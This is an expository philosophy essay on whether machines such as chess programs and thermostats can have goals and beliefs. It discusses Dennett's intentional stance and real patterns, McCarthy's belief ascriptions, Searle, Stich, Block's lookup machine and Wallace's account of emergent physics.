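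This is some evidence that the number plays part of the role of a want, but interventions alone cannot show that it is one. If an engineer raised the price setting in a vending machine, the same coin would no longer release a drink. The setting is a cause, but few people would say that the vending machine wants more money. Woodward's account identifies causes, but we need a theory of goals to determine which of them are goals.

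An example the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Fred Dretske also raises a problem about content. A vending machine accepts a quarter because of the coin's physical make-up. It would accept a good counterfeit just as readily, so whether a United States mint produced the coin makes no difference. Similarly, the chess machine's circuits would treat the stored 9 exactly as they do now if it stood for something other than a queen. So perhaps the number affects the move, but the fact that it stands for a queen does not.

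Yablo thinks this sets too high a standard for causes, and he borrows an example from W. V. Quine. A cat jumps onto a roof because it wants to get there. Many different brain states would count as that want, and no manageable anatomical description would pick out all of them and nothing else. They are united by their relation to the roof. Chess programs may be similar. One values the queen at 9, another at 900, and a third uses a neural network with no separate entry for her. If their states have only a connection with queens in common, a description that mentions queens may be the proportional one. A critic can reply that the connection exists only because people use these machines to play chess.

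## Is successful prediction enough to make the attribution true?

The person playing against the chess machine can ignore the dispute about causes. To help predict the machine's next move, she says that it wants to keep its queen. If her predictions are usually right, perhaps that is enough to make her statement true. Two early papers, Dennett's *Intentional Systems* and McCarthy's *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), come close to this position. McCarthy asks when people may say that a machine believes something.

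### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett describes three "stances" that an opponent could take towards a chess computer. From the physical stance, she would predict its moves by applying the laws of nature to the exact state of its circuits. This would succeed in principle but take a hopeless amount of work. People usually save the physical stance for breakdowns, as when someone predicts that a machine won't respond because it isn't plugged in.

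From the design stance, she would rely on how the machine is supposed to work. If she has Shannon's program, she can follow its instructions by hand and find that move A scores −6 and move B scores +1. She doesn't need to know what the circuits are made of, but she has to assume that every part does its job. The parts can be large, such as a component that suggests strategies and another that tests their consequences, or small, such as transistors and switches.

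From the intentional stance, she would ask which move is most rational for a player with the machine's goals and information. She must also assume that the design is good enough to find that move, and decide what the machine's goals are, how much each one matters, and what information it has. In Dennett's example, a prediction might depend on whether the computer has information about its opponent's fondness for exchanging knights and bishops.

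| Stance | Prediction | What she assumes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | These voltages will lead to those voltages, which print B | She has the right starting state and the right laws | The calculation is too long to finish |
| Design | The program will score B higher than A and play B | Nothing breaks | A chip overheats |
| Intentional | It will play B, because a queen is too much to pay for a knight | Nothing breaks, and the machine plays well | The program ignores replies and plays A |

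The intentional stance can also fail when the machine's goals and information don't favour any one move, or when the person predicting is worse than the machine at finding the best one. Every human opponent of a strong chess engine now has the second problem. They can still predict that the engine won't give away its queen for nothing and will probably win, but they often can't predict which move it will play.

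Someone playing chess against a computer uses the intentional stance because she can't carry out the physical or design stance during a game. Dennett calls the intentional stance's predictions "very precarious" and says they come true often enough to be useful thanks to the designers of chess programs.

### What Dennett's definition leaves open

Dennett defines an intentional system as one whose behaviour someone can, at least sometimes, explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. He adds that a thing is an intentional system only relative to a strategy that someone uses to make sense of its behaviour.

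He thinks doubts about whether the chess computer *really* has beliefs are misplaced, because his definition doesn't imply either that it has them or that they are a fiction. Someone playing against the computer who dislikes the word "belief" can talk of "belief-analogues" or "information complexes" instead, and she will do the same reasoning and expect the same moves.

Dennett thinks that people gain little by replacing "belief" with "information". Someone who owns an encyclopaedia in a language he can't read possesses the information in it, in a sense, but he can't use it to decide anything. The chess computer must possess information in a stronger sense, because it uses the information to choose a move. Dennett considers possessing information in this way to be already much like believing it.

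He also argues that a prediction can succeed without revealing how the behavior is produced. Suppose you bet that more than nine hundred out of a thousand mathematicians will answer "thirty-five" when asked for seven times five. You would almost certainly win, but you would learn nothing about how they do arithmetic, because you assumed only that they were able and willing to do it. Similarly, an opponent who correctly predicts that the machine will keep its queen hasn't found out whether it stores the queen's value as 9 or uses a neural network.

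This is why Dennett thought intentional explanations were incomplete. If a theorist says that one part of a system sends a message to another, something has to understand the message. Dennett compared this to taking out a loan of intelligence, which the theorist repays by finding a mechanism that does the job without anything inside it having to understand the message. In Shannon's program, the piece values and the order that compares two memory boxes would repay the loan that the opponent takes out when she says the machine prefers B.

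How much this paper supports the description-only view depends on what varies with the predictor. How easily someone can pick a lock depends on her skill, but the arrangement of the pins does not. Likewise, whether the opponent can predict the machine from its supposed wants depends partly on her, but it doesn't follow that whatever makes her predictions come true also depends on her.

### The thermostat's three beliefs

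John McCarthy, the computer scientist who invented the term "artificial intelligence", proposed that a statement such as "the machine believes that p" is *legitimate* when it expresses the same information about the machine that it would express about a person. Separately, he called such a statement *useful* when it helps people understand the machine's structure or behaviour, or repair or improve the machine.

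His best-known example is legitimate, he thought, but not very useful. A simple thermostat turns the heat on when the room is a degree colder than the setting and off when it is a degree warmer. McCarthy ascribes three possible beliefs to it and one goal, that the room should be OK. With the thermostat set to 70 degrees, they work like this:

| Temperature | Belief | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 69 or below | The room is too cold | Turns the heat on |
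| Between 69 and 71 | The room is OK | Leaves the heat as it is |
| 71 or above | The room is too hot | Turns the heat off |

The thermostat has no other beliefs, not even about whether the heat is on. It also doesn't have to understand the concept "too cold", because the structure of the sentence we use to describe its belief belongs to our language and not to the thermostat.

McCarthy admitted that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat to understand it, and said he made the claim partly as a provocation. But he saw some benefit even here, because the same three beliefs fit all thermostats, even those that measure temperature with quite different mechanisms. When the upstairs of his own house became too hot, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was too cold there. In fact, the downstairs controller had "tried" to shut off the hot water and couldn't,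 because a valve was stuck.

Attributing beliefs to programs becomes more useful as the programs become more complicated, even for someone who has the complete code. That person usually can't observe the program's state at a given moment, and a simulation might run a billion times too slowly. McCarthy's example was a time-sharing system, which lets many people use one computer. If it won't run a user's program, perhaps it believes that the user has used up his quota or doesn't want to run anything. An engineer can often test these guesses while knowing little about the system's internal workings.

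### How McCarthy defines a belief

Stapp's and Kim's arguments both left open whether anyone can define a goal or a belief in non-mental terms. McCarthy thought people had trouble doing so because their methods of definition were too weak, and he proposed two other methods.

One is *definition relative to an approximate theory*. Some concepts, he argued, have a meaning only within a simplified theory and can't be more precise than that theory allows. Suppose a ski instructor says that a student wouldn't have fallen if he had bent his knees, and a colleague blames the way he placed his weight. They watch a film and agree that it was the knees. They can settle the matter because they share a theory of skiing that treats knee bend and weight placement as separate quantities. Neither has to imagine a complete alternative world in which the student's knees are bent.

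McCarthy gives a small mathematical version. Suppose u = f(x, y, z), with f(1, 1, 1) = 3 and f(2, 1, 1) = 5. If x, y and z are all 1 now, then "if x were 2, u would be 5" is true in the theory, because there it means changing x and leaving y and z alone. Outside the theory, someone could object that if x were 2, y would have changed too.

The sentence "if the queen had been worth 1, the machine would have played A" works the same way. A programmer's theory of the machine treats the queen's value, the search and the position as separate variables. A list of voltages does not separate them, and many different complete lists would count as the same machine with a lower value for the queen. McCarthy warned that a useful concept may seem to vanish when people examine it too closely and try to define it by complete states of the world. The queen's value would seem to vanish in this way to someone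 who searched for it in Stapp's grid.

This leaves open which approximate theories to accept, and an opponent of machine beliefs can refuse to apply a theory of belief to a thermostat. McCarthy's other tool, the *second-order structural definition*, gives standards for judging such a theory.

Write B(s, p) for "when the machine is in state s, it believes the sentence p". The thermostat's table is a definition of B for one machine. McCarthy thought it impossible to write a single definition of this kind that would cover every machine. He therefore moved up a level, to a condition β(W, M, B), which says that B is a *good* account of what machine M believes in world W. The beliefs themselves may be false. Among his criteria for a good account are these:

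- The beliefs include the more obvious consequences of one another and are as consistent as possible.
- They change in reasonable ways, for instance through observation.
- The machine does what it believes will achieve its goals.
- The account ascribes no more beliefs than it takes to explain the machine's behaviour and internal changes.

One machine may have several good accounts. McCarthy's rule is that the machine believes p in a given state if it does so under every reasonably good account. He compares this to solving a cryptogram. A solver never proves that her solution is the only one, but people almost never find two different solutions unless the message is very short.

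A thermostat is rather like a very short coded message, which can be read in more than one way. McCarthy offers a second account of it, with one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be, and he says it isn't clear which account is better. The two accounts still overlap, because the beliefs that the room is at 60 degrees and should be at 70 obviously imply the first account's belief that the room is too cold.

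### Beliefs about the machine's insides

McCarthy said that his reasons for ascribing mental qualities to machines were very similar to Dennett's. But McCarthy's formal definition of belief assigns beliefs to states of the machine, while the person playing against the computer in Dennett's chess example makes no claim about what happens inside it.

*Dennett on Intentional Systems* (Stich 2011) repeats Dennett's example of two robots, Ruth and Sally, that behave as a woman named Mary would. Ruth's internal processes closely resemble Mary's. Sally's program gives the same outputs for the same inputs, apart from details such as delays in responding, but uses a quite different method. As Dennett sees it, Mary's beliefs and desires are equally good for predicting the actions of both robots despite this difference. McCarthy would want to know whether Sally has states that change as the beliefs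 are supposed to change.

This allows McCarthy to disagree with an opponent whose predictions are correct. He thought Dennett credited chess programs with too much, because almost all their beliefs were about particular positions rather than chess in general. No program at the time could represent the idea that White might cramp Black's position by putting pressure on a weak pawn. If a program attacked such a pawn move after move, an opponent who credited it with that plan might predict its moves well, but in McCarthy's view she would be wrong about what it believed.

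He did not require a machine to store its beliefs as sentences. The sentences in B are in whatever language the person describing the machine finds convenient, so he was willing to discuss the beliefs of dogs and corporations in English.

### Thermostats and lecterns

Searle thought McCarthy's claim that thermostats have beliefs was absurd. Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints a passage in which Searle calls the claim his favourite exaggeration about computers and recalls asking McCarthy which beliefs his thermostat had. McCarthy replied that it had three. Searle's underlying objection, in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, was that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that implies otherwise is wrong.

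In notes for a magazine article, McCarthy (1983) answered the charge that he ascribed beliefs carelessly. He compared leaving out simple cases, such as thermostats, to starting the number system at two because nobody needs numbers to count nothing or a single thing. Mathematicians include zero and one because the system makes more sense with them. He also did not think complexity was enough to justify ascribing beliefs, pointing out that cars are more complex than thermostats, yet it is hard to ascribe beliefs or goals to them.

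The analogy explains why someone might want to include thermostats, but it doesn't show that they belong. Searle could use McCarthy's own test against him. If you hear that a person believes the room is too cold, you learn that she may put on a sweater or complain to the landlord, and that she knows what a room is. You learn almost none of this when you hear the same about a thermostat. Whether the statement expresses "the same information" in both cases therefore depends on how much of what it tells you about the person must also be true of the thermostat. McCarthy wanted to ascribe mental qualities one at a time, without making any of them conditional on the others, but Searle would say that a belief separated from all the rest is no longer a belief.

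A lectern seems to make the problem worse. Someone could say that it wants to stay where it is and believes that standing still is the best way to do so. The resulting prediction, that it will stay there, is extremely reliable.

McCarthy's last criterion deals with this case. He says it leads us to assign no beliefs to stones, which don't change or do anything. An account of the lectern without beliefs explains its behaviour as well as one with two beliefs, so the account without beliefs is better.

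Dennett's 1971 paper has a less secure answer. He recommends the intentional stance when there is reason to think a system is well designed and the other stances are impractical. Neither condition holds for the lectern, since anyone can predict from ordinary physics that it won't move until somebody pushes it. But these conditions are advice about when the stance is useful, and his definition requires only that ascribing beliefs and desires enable someone to explain and predict the behaviour. Making the advice part of the definition would exclude the lectern, but it would also exclude the thermostat, and perhaps a small chess program for anyone patient enough to work through its code.

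### Players who make mistakes

The intentional stance assumes rationality, but people are often irrational. Stich considers a boy at a lemonade stand who gives him two cents too little in change. Stich assumes that the boy isn't good at sums yet, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or that he is a cheat. In another example, an astronaut can see a nearby asteroid through the window but forgets to allow for its gravity when setting the controls. We ordinarily explain both mistakes in terms of belief, but an ideally rational system would make neither. Stich therefore argues that if "belief" meant only what it means in Dennett's theory, we could no longer describe such mistakes.

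The chess machine can fail either because it lacks information or because it doesn't combine the information it has. If the program ignores replies to its moves, its opponent can say that it didn't know about the danger and keep treating it as rational but less informed. The machine Shannon sketched, however, keeps a list of tactical facts. Suppose the list records that a knight is pinned and that the same knight is the queen's only defender, but the program never combines the two entries. We would naturally say that the machine knew both facts and failed to put them together. The astronaut made the same mistake, and crediting the machine with less information would misdescribe it.

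Stich finds two replies in Dennett's writings. The first, the *hard line*, is that a description in terms of beliefs fails where the agent is irrational, and the predictor has to use the design stance instead. A chess player may predict that her opponent will forget about a knight once she moves her queen. Dennett regards this as a loose generalization about human weakness, and thinks a rigorous version would no longer be a prediction from the intentional stance. Stich replies that people routinely and easily describe familiar errors in terms of beliefs.

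On the *soft line*, the predictor models an imperfect believer, with a limited memory or a weakness in reasoning. Dennett at first resisted this, comparing it to adding a rule to chess that allows a certain number of illegal moves per game. He later accepted that people learn generalizations about such flaws from experience, but maintained that these generalizations rest on a framework that assumes rationality.

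The soft line is more believable, but it changes the theory. The predictor now has many models of imperfect believers and has to find out which one fits this machine, which she can't do just by assuming that the machine is rational. Stich's own proposal drops the ideal of rationality altogether. On his view, people describe other minds by comparing them with their own, so they can easily describe someone who makes mistakes they could imagine making, but they have trouble describing a mind that reasons very differently. He also takes beliefs to be inner states that help to cause behaviour. A system without states organized in this way would therefore have no beliefs, even if attributing beliefs to it had predicted its behaviour well.

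### A machine that looks everything up

*Psychologism and Behaviorism*, by Block, describes a machine that gives sensible answers without working anything out. A team of programmers lists every hour-long typed conversation in which one side's contributions make sense. When somebody types a sentence, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with it and prints the next sentence. Each time the person types something else, the machine does the same with the whole conversation so far. Block says the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", even though it can converse sensibly for an hour about anything.

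A chess version would store a good move for every position. Shannon considered such a dictionary in his paper and dismissed it as impractical because it would need about 10^43 entries. An opponent could predict this machine, just as she predicts Shannon's, by assuming that it wanted to keep its queen, even though it would never compute a −6 or compare two moves.

One objection is that no one could build Block's machine. If there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of twenty words, and an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them, there are 10^1500 possible conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. Block answers that he is attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*, which a merely conceivable machine can refute. But a merely conceivable machine has little force against the practical claim that good play is strong evidence of an ability to work out moves.

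Another objection is that Block's argument would apply to every program, since every program owes its intelligence to its programmers. Block replies that a machine with general methods of learning or problem solving would have an intelligence of its own, even though people had built those methods in. When his lookup machine makes a pun, by contrast, a programmer has already thought of it. Shannon's program is closer to the machine with general methods, because it can work out the −6 in a position that Shannon never considered.

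Block's argument is about intelligence, but his chess example suggests that it also applies to wants and beliefs. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, black against one and white against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. The first grandmaster can predict Jones's moves very well by assuming that Jones understands the position deeply and wants to win. The predictions succeed because the second grandmaster, not Jones, has that understanding and desire.

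According to Stich, Dennett conceded that we would have to revise our views if some people turned out to be puppets that Martians control remotely. Yet the puppets' behaviour would be as predictable as before. Stich argues that if we would stop crediting them with beliefs, our ordinary concept of belief must require more than predictability.

The 1971 definition is consistent with these cases, because it counts the lookup machine and the puppets as intentional systems without implying that they really have beliefs. But the cases do count against the view that successful prediction is *enough* for belief. McCarthy's verdict on the lookup machine is harder to work out. The machine's place in the table changes as the pieces move, so a good account might credit it with beliefs about where the pieces are. It has no state that corresponds to considering a move and rejecting it, but some of McCarthy's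 criteria concern only behaviour, and the machine would meet those as well as any player.

### Whose prediction counts?

The opponent in Dennett's example didn't build the machine, and what its designers say about it doesn't matter to her. If they announced that it wanted to lose its queen, anyone who believed them would predict its moves badly. Dennett also imagines explorers who ascribe beliefs and desires to the inhabitants of a distant planet. Nobody designed these creatures, but the explorers have reason to think natural selection has fitted them to their surroundings. So his view differs from the version of the description-only view on which a machine's goals exist in its designer's words.

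A person can take different stances toward the same machine without contradicting herself. She can treat it as a rational player when she plays against it, follow its program when she wants to improve it, and check its wiring when it breaks.

McCarthy gives the designer a slightly larger role. He thought the beliefs people ascribe to a program would probably resemble the structure its designer had in mind, which makes them helpful for finding errors. But he noted that the people who correct a time-sharing system often didn't write it. The beliefs they ascribe to it have to fit how the system works now, whatever its designer intended.

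Even so, the 1971 account depends partly on the limitations of whoever is predicting the machine. If an engineer acquires a simulator fast enough to calculate each of the machine's moves from its circuits, she no longer has any practical reason to mention its wants, even though the machine hasn't changed. The machine's opponent still does. Dennett later argued that an engineer who left the wants out would miss a real pattern.

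## Can goals and beliefs be real patterns in a physical machine?

Dennett's 1971 definition counted a chess computer as an intentional system but left open whether it really had beliefs. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, made the stronger claim that if people can reliably predict a wide range of a system's behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it, the system is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word". He denied that this makes belief depend on who does the predicting. People can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, he wrote, but whether it would succeed is an objective fact.

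### What the Martians miss

The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested a hard case for this view, in which Martians are so clever that people are as simple to them as thermostats are to engineers. The Martians can use the motions of particles to predict everything that happens on Wall Street, including the ink marks that will record the day's closing prices. Since they never need the intentional stance, it may seem that people have no beliefs from the Martians' point of view.

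Dennett replies that the Martians could still miss a real pattern. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, and they predict exactly how his fingers will move as he dials and how his vocal cords will vibrate. They have still missed the pattern if they don't see that he could have placed the same order with countless other movements, or a different broker could have placed it, and the market would have carried on in the same way.

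He also imagines a Martian and a human competing to predict what happens after a woman answers her telephone. They hear her ask whether the caller is coming home within the hour with the boss, and tell him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop outside and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same thing, but only after calculating the car's whole journey, including how the driver slows down at an intersection five miles away to avoid a collision. The Martian can't understand how the human did it with so little information.

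The engineer whose simulator calculates every move of the chess machine from its circuits is in the Martians' position. She can predict that the machine will play B, but she can't learn from this prediction that a machine with quite different circuits would also have refused to give up its queen for a knight. She could find that out by simulating the other machine too. The example therefore shows that someone can calculate everything that will happen without noticing what the different cases have in common. It doesn't show that physics leaves the pattern out.

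### When is a pattern real?

Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) explains more exactly what the Martians miss. He printed six frames of dots. Each began as ten rows of ninety dots, with every row alternating between ten black dots and ten white, so that the frame showed five black bars. His program then changed dots at random. It changed 1 per cent of them in frame D, where the bars are still obvious, and half of them in frame F, where nobody could tell that there had been any bars.

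Suppose you want to send someone one of these frames. You could always send a *bit map*, which gives the colour of each dot in turn and takes 900 bits. Or you could send the rule for drawing the bars and a list of the dots that break it. Dennett adapts the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness to say that the data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

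Suppose, as a rough estimate, that the rule takes 50 bits to state and the number of exceptions takes another 10. The position of each exception also takes 10 bits, because 10 bits can distinguish 1,024 positions. Frame D has 9 exceptions, so its description takes 50 + 10 + 90 = 150 bits. Frame B has 90 exceptions, so its description would take 960 bits, more than the bit map takes, even though the bars are easy to see.

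But the sender and receiver can shorten the message by agreeing on a numbering of all the possible sets of 90 dots, so that the sender transmits only the number of the right set. For k exceptions this takes log₂ C(900, k) bits, where C(900, k) is the number of ways to choose k dots out of 900. For frame B that is about 418 bits, or 478 with the rule and the number of exceptions.

| Frame | Dots that break the rule | Bits if each is listed | Bits if the whole set has a number |
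|---|---|---|---|
| D | 9 | 150 | 130 |
| B | 90 | 960 | 478 |
| A and C | 225 | 2,310 | 785 |
| E | 297 | 3,030 | 878 |
| F | 450 | 4,560 | 955 |

By this test, the bars in frame B were real before anyone thought of the second method. Frame F fails the test, although the program that printed it started with the same bars. This matters for the description-only view because it means that a designer's intentions do not determine which patterns are there.

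The same arithmetic applies to a chess program's moves. If there are 30 legal moves in each position, recording one move takes about 4.9 bits, so recording 40 moves takes about 196. Dennett remarks that usually only half a dozen or so of the legal moves are worth considering. If the machine always plays one of six such moves, someone who knows that it is trying to win needs only about 2.6 bits a move, or 103 for the game, which saves 93 bits. That person also needs instructions for working out which moves are sensible. If the instructions take 10,000 bits, this method uses far more bits than it saves for one game. Over a thousand games it saves more than 80,000 bits, minus the bits needed to list the moves that don't fit.

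This better answers the objection that a lectern could be said to want to stay where it is. "It didn't move" is already a very short description, and adding a belief and a desire only makes it longer.

A copy of the chess program would do better still. Anyone who had it could work out every move in advance, so the sender wouldn't need to send any. But Dennett's test requires only that a description be shorter than the bit map, even if a shorter one exists. He imagines Jones, who bets on the next dot using a simple pattern and accepts many errors, and Brown, who has found some order in what Jones treats as noise. Brown makes fewer mistakes but works harder for each prediction. Jones can still get rich from his bets, which he couldn't do if his pattern were an illusion.

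### A grid with no gliders in its rules

Dennett's main example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. It is a grid of square cells, each either ON or OFF, and time advances in ticks. Each cell has eight neighbours, counting diagonals, and one rule determines its next state:

- If exactly two neighbours are ON, the cell stays as it is.
- If exactly three neighbours are ON, the cell is ON at the next tick.
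- Otherwise, the cell is OFF at the next tick.

A horizontal row of three ON cells, with everything around them OFF, becomes a column after one tick. The middle cell has two ON neighbours, so it stays ON. Each end cell has only one, so it goes OFF. The cells directly above and below the middle one have three, so they come ON. After another tick, the column becomes a row again.

A *glider* is an arrangement of five ON cells that reappears after four ticks, one cell further along a diagonal. The cells themselves never move, and the rule covers only cells. Someone who knows how a glider behaves can predict that one heading down and to the right will be 100 cells further in each direction after 400 ticks, without applying the rule. The prediction fails if the glider runs into something, such as an *eater*, an arrangement that can destroy a glider in four ticks and then repair itself.

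Mathematicians have proved that one could build a general-purpose computer out of such pieces, using streams of gliders to carry its data. Dennett quotes the writer William Poundstone's estimate that a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would need about 10^13 cells. At one millimetre per cell, a screen showing it would be three kilometres across. The computer could run any chess program, so it could play chess against itself. Someone who looked at the cells would probably have no idea what they were doing. But if she worked out which streams of gliders stood for which moves, she could predict the next stream by asking what White ought to play, instead of calculating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks.

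This grid closely resembles the one in Stapp's argument, where each small computer responds only to its neighbours. The rule for the cells is complete, with no reference to gliders or chess. Yet an observer can make successful predictions by asking what White ought to play, and that success needs an explanation. Stapp could call talk of what White wants a convenient shorthand. Dennett can agree, and add that a shorthand works only if the data have some order that makes it possible.

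Dennett also rejects the idea that such patterns have no effects. A "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo because more of the passersby in New York come to believe that lunch is free. Changing the colour of the letters makes less difference than changing what they mean to readers. Dennett holds that finding a pattern that supports predictions like these is finding a cause, while Kim would say that it shows only dependence.

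The Game of Life may make patterns seem simpler and flimsier than they are. In *Patterns All The Way Up*, Ladyman points out that the cells don't act on one another, because a computer updates them. Gliders also show up in only one kind of data, whereas scientists expect to detect a real object in several independent ways. Some people who doubted that atoms exist, such as the mathematician Henri Poincaré, accepted them when different methods of counting them gave the same answer. Unlike a glider, the chess machine's goal shows up in more than one way. It can be seen in the moves, and an engineer can also find the stored values and change them to see whether the moves change.

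### Tigers and vibrating crystals

The philosopher of physics David Wallace argues that real physics is no stricter than this about what exists, though a defender of Stapp might say it is. In *Everett and Structure* (2002), he tries to show how ordinary objects such as cats could exist if quantum mechanics is true, even though they do not appear in its basic equations.

Wallace gives the example of predicting how a tiger will hunt. To do this by tracking its molecules, you would have to solve about 10^35 equations at once. Describing the tiger in terms of its cells would help, and using zoological concepts such as deer, grass and camouflage would help far more. Each step makes the predictions slightly less certain but vastly easier. He thinks that even if somebody solved all the equations, the paths of the molecules would not explain why the tiger ate the deer, because nearly all the detail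 would be irrelevant.

From this he draws what he calls Dennett's Criterion. A large-scale object is a pattern, and whether the pattern is real depends on the usefulness of the theories that include it, particularly how well they explain and how reliably they predict.

Wallace argues that physicists already work this way. In principle, they could describe the vibrations in a crystal atom by atom, but in practice they describe them as a collection of *phonons*, a kind of *quasi-particle* that behaves in most respects like a particle. Physicists can create and destroy phonons, detect them by bouncing neutrons off them, and sometimes time how long they take to cross the crystal. Wallace says that there is no better evidence than this for "real" particles, and that it would therefore be absurd to deny that quasi-particles exist.

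There is no exact point at which phonons stop existing. The phonon description works well when phonons decay slowly compared with the time they take to travel. It becomes less useful as they decay faster, until the physicist does better to describe the atoms instead. Wallace compares this to a valley and a mountain, which have no precise boundary between them. A goal could have a blurred boundary too. If an engineer gradually adds random errors to the chess machine's comparisons, at some stage it no longer makes sense to say the machine is trying to win, but there may be no single error that removes the goal.

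Wallace also uses Dennett's chess computer, moving from a description in terms of electrons to one in terms of program steps, and then to one in terms of beliefs and plans. But he adds in a footnote that it is highly contentious whether the computer *really* believes anything. For his purposes, it could merely "pseudo-plan" and "pseudo-believe", and the description would explain just as much.

Someone who accepts his criterion can therefore say that something real in the machine explains its moves, and still doubt that it is a belief. Similarly, calling phonons quasi-particles leaves open how much they are like electrons, but it doesn't mean that nothing is crossing the crystal.

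A later paper, *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond* (Wallace, 2024), uses the example of a sealed box of fluid. One theory describes about 10^24 atoms, and another describes a continuous fluid with a density and temperature at every point. Fluids don't appear in the first theory, but physicists can derive the second theory from it, at least approximately. If that makes fluids a convenient fiction, then atoms are a fiction too, because physicists derive the theory of atoms from deeper theories, in which electrons themselves are patterns in quantum fields.

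This answers the argument that a machine can't contain goals because it contains only particles and fields. A physicist who reasoned that way would also have to give up particles, and perhaps fields, since Wallace thinks today's field theories approximate something deeper. But his reply doesn't show that anyone can derive a theory of goals from a lower-level theory, as physicists have derived much of the theory of fluids from the theory of atoms.

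### Useful to whom?

Wallace's criterion mentions usefulness, which can vary from person to person. Zoology would be no help to a Martian who could track every molecule, but it would be strange if tigers were therefore less real for the Martian.

Wallace sees a related difficulty. If one scientist uses a pattern in her work and calls it real, and another uses the same pattern but doesn't call it real, their science will be identical, so it is hard to see what the first has added. He responds by separating a mathematical fact from a choice of language. The fact is that some large-scale features of the atoms approximately obey the equations for fluids. Saying "there is a fluid" is the most helpful way to express this, and what counts as helpful depends partly on people. For the chess machine, the fact would be that its moves approximately follow from the aim of winning. "It wants to win" would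 be one way to express that fact, and it might or might not be the best.

In their 2007 book *Every Thing Must Go*, James Ladyman and Don Ross tried to define real patterns without any reference to a user. As Wallace describes their view, a pattern is real if one could compress the information from some physically possible perspective. Nobody has to occupy that perspective, so the pattern in the chess machine's moves is still real even if everyone who plays against it has a perfect simulator.

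They also require that the pattern be *projectible*, meaning that it supports predictions about cases beyond those in which it was found. If you look through a hundred games for long enough, you may notice that the machine moved a rook on every tenth move. Describing that pattern would shorten the record of those games slightly, but it wouldn't help you predict the next hundred unless something caused the pattern. Attributing the goal of winning to the machine would help you predict its moves in new games and against new opponents, as well as what it would have done if the knight had been protected.

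Ladyman sums up the view as "to be is to be a real pattern", and he and Ross apply it to everything, without assuming a bottom level made of something else. They also hold that what exists depends on scale, so a description in terms of gases does not apply to a few particles in a vast space. On such a view, someone examining a single transistor would be looking at the wrong scale to find a goal.

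### Too many patterns

Calling a pattern real means little unless the pattern rules something out. In *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, McAllister (2026) argues that any set of data can be split into any pattern of the same length plus a remainder. For example, the numbers 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 can be split into the pattern 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 plus the remainder 1, −1, 2, −1, 3. They can also be split into the pattern 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 plus the remainder 2, −1, 1, −3, 0, and in infinitely many other ways.

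Scientists often find several patterns in the same data and give each one a different cause. McAllister notes that measurements of sea height show a bulge of about twenty kilometres at the equator, caused by the earth's rotation; broad hills and valleys of up to about 150 metres, caused by variations in the earth's gravity; and much smaller differences, caused by tides and currents. A pattern can therefore leave a great deal of the variation in the data unaccounted for and still have a cause in the world. He concludes that the tests proposed by Dennett, Ladyman and Ross cannot separate real patterns from spurious ones, and that if any pattern is real, all of them are.

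If McAllister is right, calling the chess machine's goal a real pattern tells us almost nothing, because the machine would also have the pattern of trying to lose, with an enormous remainder of moves that don't fit. But describing the machine as trying to win shortens the record of a thousand games and helps to predict the next one, while describing it as trying to lose would make the record longer. The compression test therefore separates the two descriptions, as it separates frame D from frame F. McAllister asks why a shorter description should be a sign of something in the world. Projectibility gives at least part of an answer, since a description that keeps succeeding in new cases is unlikely to do so by accident.

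### Rival descriptions of one player

Even good patterns can conflict. Dennett imagines Brown and Jones each working out the beliefs and desires of a woman named Ella, such as whether she thinks she should bring her queen out early in chess. Their accounts are similar but sometimes make different predictions. When they differ, each is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and neither can find any order in his errors that would let him improve his account. Dennett thinks that both patterns may then be equally real, with no deeper fact about which beliefs Ella has.

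The philosopher Donald Davidson compared such cases to measuring temperature in Fahrenheit and Celsius, where two different numbers represent the same temperature. Dennett rejects the comparison because people using the two scales never disagree about what will happen next, whereas Brown and Jones do.

This concession means that a question like "did Ella really want that?" may sometimes have no answer. Beliefs still aren't a matter of opinion, because it is a fact about Ella that these two accounts of her succeed and many others would be wrong.

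People can look inside a chess program. Suppose one spectator says the machine wants to win pieces, another says it wants room to move, and each predicts most of its moves. If the machine uses Shannon's fuller formula, an engineer will find that it counts both. Each spectator was partly right, and the engineer can work out when each will be wrong. Dennett would say she has switched from the intentional stance to the design stance. That seems right, but it is also a reason to think that the machine's goals have more to do with its design than the spectators' successful predictions suggest.

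### Is a pattern in the moves a belief?

Dennett contrasts his "mild realism" with the philosopher Jerry Fodor's "industrial-strength" realism. For Fodor, the pattern that people see in behaviour counts as belief only if a matching pattern of structures in the brain produces it. Dennett replies that very different processes can produce similar patterns. He made the bars in his six frames by adding noise to perfect bars. He then made similar bars without using a perfect set at any stage, by starting with loose clusters of black dots and repeatedly changing dots to match the majority in a small strip, which gradually sharpened the edges.

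He therefore separates two claims in *True Believers*. The first, which he considers beyond doubt, is that people's behaviour has a real pattern that we can describe in terms of beliefs and desires. The second is that a roughly matching pattern inside the brain produces the pattern in behaviour. He thinks some version of the second claim will probably turn out to be true, because it is hard to see how else a brain of limited size could cope with so many situations. But he thinks someone can doubt it without doubting the first.

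If a lookup machine like Block's, with a stored answer for every position, played exactly the same moves as Shannon's program, the two sets of moves would have the same pattern. By the 1981 standard, both machines would want to keep their queens. Anyone who thinks only Shannon's program could want this, because only it compares the consequences of its moves, needs a criterion beyond patterns in behaviour.

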